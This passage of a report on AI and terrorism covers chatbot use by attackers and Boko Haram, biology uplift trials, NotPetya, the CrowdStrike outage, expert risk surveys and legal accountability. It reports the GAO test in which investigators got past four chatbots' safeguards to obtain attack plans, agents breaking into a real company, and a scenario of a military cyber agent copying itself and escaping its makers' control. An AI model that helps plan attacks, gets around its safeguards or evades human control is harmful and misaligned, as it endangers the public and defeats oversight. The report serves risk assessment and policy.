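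Russia's published doctrine has since moved the other way. Since 2020 it has allowed for a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, and in 2024 Russia extended this to large-scale launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to leave opponents uncertain and that the old procedures may still apply. If Russia launched on such data, a person would probably still give the order, but they would have to do so before any explosion could show whether the data was right.

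## AI help for terrorists

Terrorists usually have to build or obtain a weapon before they can use it, and AI could help by supplying knowledge or planning that they lack. Fighters in Nigeria and attackers in several other countries have asked chatbots for such help, mostly with bombs, guns and other conventional weapons. There is no well-documented case of terrorists using AI to make a working chemical or biological weapon, so the evidence about that danger comes from history and experiments.

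### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On New Year's Day 2025, the American soldier Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people nearby suffered minor injuries, according to Fortune (2025). Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT how to build an explosive and which laws would make it harder to get materials. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*).

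OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information that was already public and had warned against illegal activities (Carrier Management, 2025). Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the Army's special forces, and had served twice in Afghanistan (Fortune, 2025), so he could probably have managed without a chatbot.

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. According to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025), records from an AI chat program show that Bartkus had used it to research powerful explosions. The FBI also arrested Daniel Park on suspicion of helping to supply large amounts of chemicals. If the FBI is right, Bartkus needed another person for the materials. The chatbot may have sped up his research, but investigators have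 not said that the bomb would have failed without it.

In November 2026 a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport examined a list of more than 30 cases, with more than 70 deaths in total, in which AI had allegedly assisted mass-casualty attackers. The total counts everyone killed in the attacks, however little the AI contributed, so HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* overstates AI's role when it describes these as deaths resulting from AI's assistance. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school had allegedly obtained a map of the campus. An engineer linked to the November 2025 attack near Delhi's Red Fort had used both ChatGPT and YouTube to research bombs. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, considers AI's specific effect hard to determine in the Las Vegas and Pirkkala cases.

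The list also includes the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which a former student killed eight people. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 over repeated questions about gun violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made more than 200 referrals to police. Investigators can therefore get a warning from someone's chatbot use that they could not get from a library book, if the company recognises it.

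Some would-be attackers never came close to carrying out an attack. A Sydney teenager, sentenced in November 2026 for preparing an attack when he was 14, had asked ChatGPT about security at the Opera House and found bomb instructions on Telegram. The judge noted that he had no concrete plans or materials (Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI*).

### Boko Haram's use of AI

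The most extensive evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two main factions of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots to help design explosive devices, plan operations and review them afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

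The factions had dedicated AI units and ran training in how to use chatbots, Juelich told AFP (eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that one of them, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), used AI to work out how to cross defensive trenches. A former ISWAP member said the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle (Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*).

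Boko Haram was killing large numbers of people long before chatbots existed. It also had weapons, recruits and opportunities to test a chatbot's advice, which most people who ask about bombs lack. The interviewees were mid-level commanders and technicians who had last taken part in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they were recalling much weaker models than today's. Interviews can establish that a group used AI, but not how many more attacks succeeded because of it.

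### How well chatbots refuse

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posing as ordinary users asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan terrorist attacks. All four avoided giving the information at first, but the investigators got around the safeguards and had a plan from each in under 12 hours. Two chatbots planned vehicle bombs, and a bomb squad commander confirmed that the design would detonate. The other two planned power grid attacks, one with a drone and one with firearms, but these plans contained some errors (Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

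GAO did not build or buy anything, and the published accounts describe no comparison group that used only a search engine. The test is therefore good evidence that safeguards fail against a persistent user, but weak evidence about how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do.

Whether a chatbot refuses also depends on how people ask. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys, and eight would help plan violence. Only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). However, Claude was one of the four chatbots that GAO later got to cooperate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra handled requests for help with violent attacks more safely than its predecessor.

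### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best historical example of how far a well-funded group can get with chemical and biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars, several university-trained scientists and its own laboratories. For years the police gave it little attention.

The cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but killed nobody. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. The cult had planned to make sarin by the ton, but the factory it built for this never worked properly. The subway attackers used a small, impure batch that others had made in a hurry, and they spread it crudely. Otherwise, far more people would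 probably have died.

Some obstacles were gaps in knowledge. The cult's anthrax bacteria were a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. It is unclear whether its scientists failed to realise this or could not get anything else. A chatbot could have explained the problem, but so could a competent microbiologist.

Most of the other obstacles were practical. Members had to keep living material uncontaminated, run a chemical plant safely and spread what they had made. Accidents poisoned some members, and smells and leaks alarmed the neighbours. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, emphasised tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing rather than reading. AI might have helped the cult diagnose its failures faster, but it could not have handled the materials. Larger quantities of a deadly substance would also have made an accident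 more likely to kill the people making it.

### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial of its kind, which tested whether help from such models improves beginners' laboratory work.

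Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

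Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could be chance, and succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

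So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a more than doubled chance of success for a beginner.

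The researchers also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist by providing a laboratory and supplies and by not asking anyone to carry out the whole process. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, and participants could use them only during sessions.

AI has a much clearer effect on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for beginners with only the internet. That is about three and a half times the accuracy. Researchers often quote the result as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference on the long-answer virology questions, one of the eight sets of tasks.

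In autumn 2026, the AI company Reflection tested its Beam model by giving beginners five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with no laboratory work and no statistically significant results. Some participants used Beam, while the others used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than the usual internet alone. This comparison helps a company decide whether releasing its model would add to the danger, but it cannot show how much help either model gives. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

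People with some training may gain more from AI than beginners do. According to the evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. A trial that tests only beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

### What AI companies concluded about their own models

In 2025 OpenAI began treating GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and turned on extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

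Anthropic distinguishes between helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon and replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such a person but could not meaningfully replace those experts. Anthropic had called the question about new weapons "a much less clear judgment" for the earlier Mythos 5, and said that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

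In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, teams of experts used the model on a difficult biological problem. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would change its conclusion.

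Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has filters that block most biology research requests and pass them to an older model. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

Such filters also obstruct legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because so many were false alarms, but continued to bar virology and toxicology. These filters protect only models that a company runs itself, not open-weight ones.

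### Cyberattack as a terrorist weapon

Terrorist groups have tried hacking for years, with modest results. In January 2015 hackers claiming to support Islamic State briefly took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command. Later that year Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a kill list. An American court sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison. Hamas has used fake profiles of young women to trick Israeli soldiers into installing spyware. These attacks produced publicity, threats and intelligence, but no physical destruction.

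In a more damaging attack in April 2015, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers. Similarly, the United States lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, but the hackers whom France blames for sabotaging supermarket refrigerators had state backing.

AI now makes some of the skills terrorists lack much easier to obtain. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using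 a freely available AI program that could take them from first attack to privileged access in under three hours (Actualno's *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*).

A terrorist group with such tools could probably steal more data and disrupt more poorly protected equipment than Islamic State ever did. To kill people, it would usually also need to understand the industrial process it was attacking, and the AI-assisted intruder in Monterrey never got past a login page. A bomb is also quicker and more visible, which matters to groups that want to frighten people. AI has made hacking easier but has done less to change these reasons for preferring a bomb.

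### Drones and combined attacks

Terrorists might also use a cyberattack to make a physical attack worse, for example by blocking emergency calls. Researchers at CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, list AI-driven attacks that overload computer systems, adaptive malware and drone swarms among the widely speculated terrorist uses of AI. Several parts of these scenarios have already happened, though mostly without AI and often without terrorists.

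| Feared combination | Closest precedent | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking emergency calls during an attack | In 2013 gunmen cut telephone cables in California, then shot at an electricity substation | They cut the cables by hand, and nobody has identified them |
| Causing a blackout during an attack | Hackers cut power in part of Ukraine in October 2022, at about the time of Russian missile strikes | The hackers worked for Russia |
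| Blinding the defenders before an assault | On 7 October 2023 Hamas drones hit cameras and communications towers along the Gaza border | Hamas used explosives, not hacking |
| Attacking with a swarm of AI-controlled drones | ISWAP sent four drones carrying grenades against a Nigerian army base | There is no sign that AI controlled the drones |

Emergency lines are easy to overload. In 2016 an Arizona teenager posted code online that made people's phones repeatedly call the emergency number, and call centres struggled to cope. There is no well-documented case of terrorists hacking an emergency service during their own attack. Attackers would have to keep their access secret until they needed it, and the service might switch to radios or a neighbouring call centre. But the physical attack could go ahead even if the hack failed, so they would lose little by trying.

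Drones are the most immediate concern because terrorists already use them. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* describes the ISWAP attack as an attempt, and as the group's first direct attack with drones, which it had previously used for surveillance. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich they had asked chatbots how to improve explosives delivered by drone. AI gave them advice on a weapon the group could already buy and fly, which is a much smaller step than making a biological weapon.

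### Whether intent, materials and practice are still the main limits

Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle to mass murder. Few people want to commit it, and those who do need materials, practice and a way to avoid the police. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point finds that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. Clara Broekaert and Colin P. Clarke likewise expect terrorists to choose tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* reports that most attacks and plots in the European Union involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods.

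The cases mostly fit this view. Livelsberger had military training, Bartkus allegedly had a supplier, and the Sydney teenager had neither materials nor a plan. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and intent, but its biological weapons program still failed.

But good advice can reduce the amount of dangerous practice a bomb-maker needs. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). DW reported in July 2026 that chatbots may also be replacing the "virtual planners" who used to coach lone attackers from abroad. A human planner can coach only a few people and may turn out to be an informant.

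AI agents can also do some of the skilled work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that they can increasingly run biological design software on their own and let experts test many more designs. That would help a group like Aum, which had trained scientists and a laboratory, more than it would help an isolated beginner.

Greater skill would not raise the danger in proportion, because the other obstacles would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how the risk of a human-caused outbreak would change if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They thought an outbreak would be twice as likely. This is only their judgement, and the same study found that forecasters had greatly overestimated how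 many people would succeed in the original trial.

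## How large the damage could be and how likely

Two events that did not involve AI show how much damage a single malicious program or software mistake can do. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Estimates of how much worse AI could make such events rest mostly on expert opinion, and experts disagree most about the worst outcomes.

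### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, released NotPetya through the update system of an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. Once inside a network, it spread by itself. It used EternalBlue, a stolen NSA hacking tool that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. NotPetya also collected passwords from each computer's memory and tried them on others, so one computer without the latest security updates could bring down a network in which all the others had them. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the hackers had no way to restore the files.

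NotPetya spread from companies' offices in Ukraine to their networks in other countries. The American drug maker Merck downloaded the infected accounting software, and NotPetya reached about 40,000 of its machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost the systems that ran many of its port terminals. In *Sandworm* (2019), the journalist Andy Greenberg describes how Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of a crucial directory that had survived in Ghana only because a power cut had taken it offline.

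NotPetya also reached Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania, probably through its software supplier Nuance. Staff could not see patients' histories or laboratory records. They lost the clinical computer system for a week and the administrative systems for nearly a month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system*. A month after the attack, Nuance had only 75% of its clients back online, TechTarget reports.

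The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) repeats the usual estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Greenberg traced that number to a White House assessment whose calculations are not public. Estimates for individual victims differ. The U.S. Department of Justice put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, the delivery company TNT Express and a large American drug company at nearly $1 billion, but Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The total is probably right only to within a factor of two or so.

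### Who paid for NotPetya

The victims and their insurers paid. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in 2020, but criminal charges don't compensate anyone.

Merck's insurers refused to pay because the company's property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. More than 30 insurers were involved at first, and by 2023 eight were still disputing $699,475,000 (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. The judges held that the exclusion required military action and that applying it to Merck would stretch the word "hostile" too far (Carrier Management, 2023). An attack on an accounting firm's software did not qualify, even if a military had carried it out.

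K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders, Focus Turns to Insurers' Proposed* (2023) calls the decision in Merck's NotPetya case the first appeals ruling on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. The ruling may have limited influence. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, days before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case (McGuireWoods (2024)). The terms are confidential (Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024)). The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with its insurer.

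Since NotPetya, insurers have rewritten their policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks explicitly. After a similar attack, many victims might have to bear the loss themselves. They could still dispute whether a state was behind the attack, which the insurer would normally have to show. Months after the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities, investigators had not publicly settled that question for all of them.

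### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for intruders on its customers' computers. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for. The file made Falcon read 21 pieces of information when the program had supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it was not supposed to use, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. A bug in CrowdStrike's own checking program had let the mismatch through, and the company sent the file to all its customers at once.

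CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, so the effects were out of proportion to the number of machines. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were running again by 29 July.

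Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they scanned showed signs of network disruption. Some of the affected services gave staff access to patient records or medical scans. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that those hospitals used its software, which is a fair criticism of the exact count.

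The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The worldwide total must have been higher, because the estimate omits smaller companies, governments and almost everyone outside the United States. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the losses. CrowdStrike's contracts limited what it owed customers, so the customers bore most of the rest. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed.

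The two events did similar amounts of damage, although one was a military attack and the other was a mistake that CrowdStrike had every reason to avoid. In both cases, a trusted update system delivered the harmful file. Neither event has an established death toll. An AI agent with permission to change software on millions of machines could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's even if it wasn't especially capable and didn't intend any harm.

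### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks.

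Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by 2030. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy. On this scale, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage were severe. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit no level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test.

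On average, survey respondents estimated a 21% chance that the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The estimate fell to 12% if they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, which the survey did not specify. If the risk were the same every year, these estimates would be equivalent to about 4.6% and 2.5% a year.

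The estimates for AI errors were lower. The experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that unintentionally produce false information. Even with precautions, they gave at least a 5% chance for each of the 24 risks, including systems that fail because they are incapable or unreliable. The estimate was 21.5% for a separate category, AI with dangerous capabilities, which covers both misuse and accidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would fit in that category, so the low figures for unreliability don't cover every kind of AI error.

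The 21% may average together forecasts about everyday cybercrime and forecasts about a single enormous attack. In a written comment, one participant argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded the catastrophic level of "$20b per year". That is the $100 billion threshold spread over five years, so this person was adding up thousands of ordinary attacks. Others may have imagined one blackout across several countries.

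Most experts expected at least substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about how likely the worst level was. Unlike cybercrime, AI-caused catastrophe has no past record from which to extrapolate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and that such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but they were using much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those on forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of about 2%.

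The survey is better evidence of which risks deserve attention than of their exact size. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for severity, and 26.8% of all participants named them among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no comparable probability. It finds that criminals and state-backed hackers already use general-purpose AI, but that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The Federation of American Scientists' report on a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts was more sceptical about what attackers had gained so far. The experts broadly agreed that attackers were using AI to improve familiar methods rather than to do anything fundamentally new. Phishing and stolen passwords still worked and made money, so criminals had little reason to change.

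Part of that assessment became outdated a year later, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The participants had known of AI agents getting around safeguards only in controlled experiments. But their point about incentives still holds, because the hackers who attacked American water systems in July 2026 apparently needed no method more sophisticated than connecting to controllers left open to the internet.

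### Whether a military cyber agent could escape control

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe how one weapon might cause a much larger disaster. They argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on power, water and fuel supplies by themselves, and will use them before testing them properly. Such an agent could copy itself across the internet and keep attacking after its makers had lost control of it. This would require only better versions of existing tools, not superintelligence.

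There is now more evidence that such an agent is technically possible than when they made the claim. In 2025 they found AI tools that could do, or nearly do, every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker chooses and carries out actions inside the target. A few months later Claude did most of the tactical work in a real espionage campaign, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised a break-in without human direction. But neither case involved physical damage.

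It is less clear that states would rush to use these agents. Dubber and Lazar think smaller countries might want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their government. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly expect competition over AI to speed up the automation of warfare, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating nuclear launches. But according to Podvig, Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic system and never adopted it.

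A cyber dead hand would also be a poor deterrent. To frighten an enemy, a state has to reveal something about the weapon, but an enemy who learns which flaws it exploits can fix them. Dubber and Lazar give nearly the same reason why countries could not verify a ban on such weapons. But NotPetya shows that a state may release a self-spreading weapon with little concern for where it goes. The malware even infected Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

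The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the agent could spread everywhere. NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes and ran on ordinary office computers. A capable AI model may take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive specialised chips, so most computers it reached could not run it. Copying a 500-gigabyte model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection also takes about 11 hours.

One objection is that defenders would notice the AI agent's network traffic. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without anyone noticing in time. They add that the agent could put its full model only on idle clusters of suitable chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere. Their answer is good on the traffic but less convincing about the chips, which are expensive to run, so their owners have a financial reason to notice unexplained use.

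The model could instead split itself among many ordinary machines, each running a part. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unreliable connections would limit this, but they regard that as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. Even then, the model would have to send data between its parts constantly, which would make it slower and easier to find.

They also argue that defenders could never be sure of removing every copy. This is believable, since the Conficker worm, which infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, was still turning up on neglected machines years later. But Conficker did not cause a lasting emergency, because a program can survive on such machines without being able to do much harm. To remain dangerous, an escaped agent would have to keep finding new flaws as defenders fixed the old ones, and keep enough computing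 power to do so.

A state's AI agent could well spread beyond its target and do more damage than NotPetya, because it could adapt when something blocked it. A permanent infestation that repeatedly shuts down power grids is much less likely with current models, though smaller and more efficient models would weaken the main objection to this scenario. Chin notes that most researchers do not regard cyberattacks as catastrophic and cites Dubber and Lazar as an exception. The protections Dubber and Lazar recommend, such as separating networks, keeping backups offline and ensuring staff can run equipment by hand, would also have helped against NotPetya.

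### How small improvements add up

Most attacks fail somewhere, so a modest improvement at each stage can greatly increase the number that succeed. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to damage a country's water or power plants. An attempt has a 10% chance of getting into the office network, then a 5% chance of reaching the controllers, then a 1% chance of causing major damage. These numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives

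1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years.

If AI doubles the chance of getting past each barrier, successes become eight times as frequent, at 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years on average.

| Assumption | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| Original chances | 0.05 |
| AI doubles only the chance of getting into the office network | 0.1 |
| AI doubles all three chances | 0.4 |
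| AI doubles all three chances and the number of attempts | 0.8 |
| Original average chances, but ten attempts come from experts | About 1.3 |

The last row shows why treating the barriers as independent can be misleading: someone good enough to pass the first barrier is much more likely than average to pass the others. Suppose that 990 of the attempts come from amateurs and ten from an expert team with a 50% chance of passing each barrier. If the amateurs' chances are slightly below the original ones, the averages across all 1,000 attempts can still be exactly 10%, 5% and 1%. But the experts alone can expect 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 successes a year, about 25 times the original total.

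The barriers can also share a weakness. If the same password opens the office network and the controllers, an attacker who steals it can get past both. Chin points out that in complex and tightly connected systems, minor failures can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. The calculation also counts successes one at a time, but attackers can hit many victims at once. The hackers who sabotaged refrigerators in France hit about 700 sites in one night. A country might have no successful attacks for 19 years and then hundreds at once, which is far more dangerous than the same number spread evenly.

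The simple multiplication can also exaggerate the danger. AI may help a lot with the first barrier but hardly at all with the third, where the attacker needs to know how the plant works. Breaking into an office network may set off an alarm that makes the next steps harder. Utilities usually improve their defences after an attack succeeds elsewhere, so the chances would not stay the same for 20 years.

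### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The researchers were helping defenders, but word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

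By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. This was a fairly good result for the defenders, though the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because five days is a short time and a careful intruder may stay quiet for months.

The day after the PHP fixes, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs used to require a great deal of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

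A proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples proves that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but such a proof cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. The experts in the Federation of American Scientists' report expected attackers to put more effort into deceiving people as AI helps defenders find and fix flaws in code.

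Defenders have an advantage when they can use AI before releasing a program, because they can remove flaws before attackers can find them. Once the program is in use, defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to update every machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. If a million websites share a flaw and 98% of them install the fix within five days, 20,000 are still open to attack. Attackers can also study the fix to locate the flaw, and AI can help them develop a working attack.

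Defenders are therefore likely to do worst with old industrial equipment, which operators update slowly or not at all. A large software company can use AI to check its code every night, but a small water utility may have no one to read the results. Over the next decade, AI may well make new software much safer while making the equipment already in use easier to attack.

Installing security fixes faster would help, but it would also increase the risk of another outage like CrowdStrike's. If the company had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But when attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, each hour of testing leaves the other 99% exposed. Operators of hospitals and power plants will have to decide which risk is greater for each fix, often before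 they know whether anyone is attacking.

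## Who is accountable

Patients harmed because a hospital installed a security fix too early or too late could try to sue the hospital. Besides the operator of the damaged system, in this case the hospital, five parties might be held accountable for a disaster: the attacker, a state, a military commander, the AI's developer and the contractor that supplied the system. Each is subject to different rules, most of which are older than the AI involved.

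### The attacker

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Most countries have a similar law. Prosecutors have to prove who broke in and that the person did so intentionally and without permission.

Using an AI agent changes little about an attacker's liability, because someone who tells an agent to break in intends the break-in. It is probably no defence that the agent went further than the attacker wanted. In 1991 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program had crashed thousands of computers in 1988. Morris had not wanted to crash anything, but the court held that intending the unauthorised access was enough to convict him.

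Finding and arresting the attacker is much harder than proving intent. Investigators have more than 350 files from the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility but have not named a suspect. Ardit Ferizi, who stole soldiers' details for Islamic State, went to an American prison only because Malaysia arrested him and handed him over.

### A state behind a cyberattack

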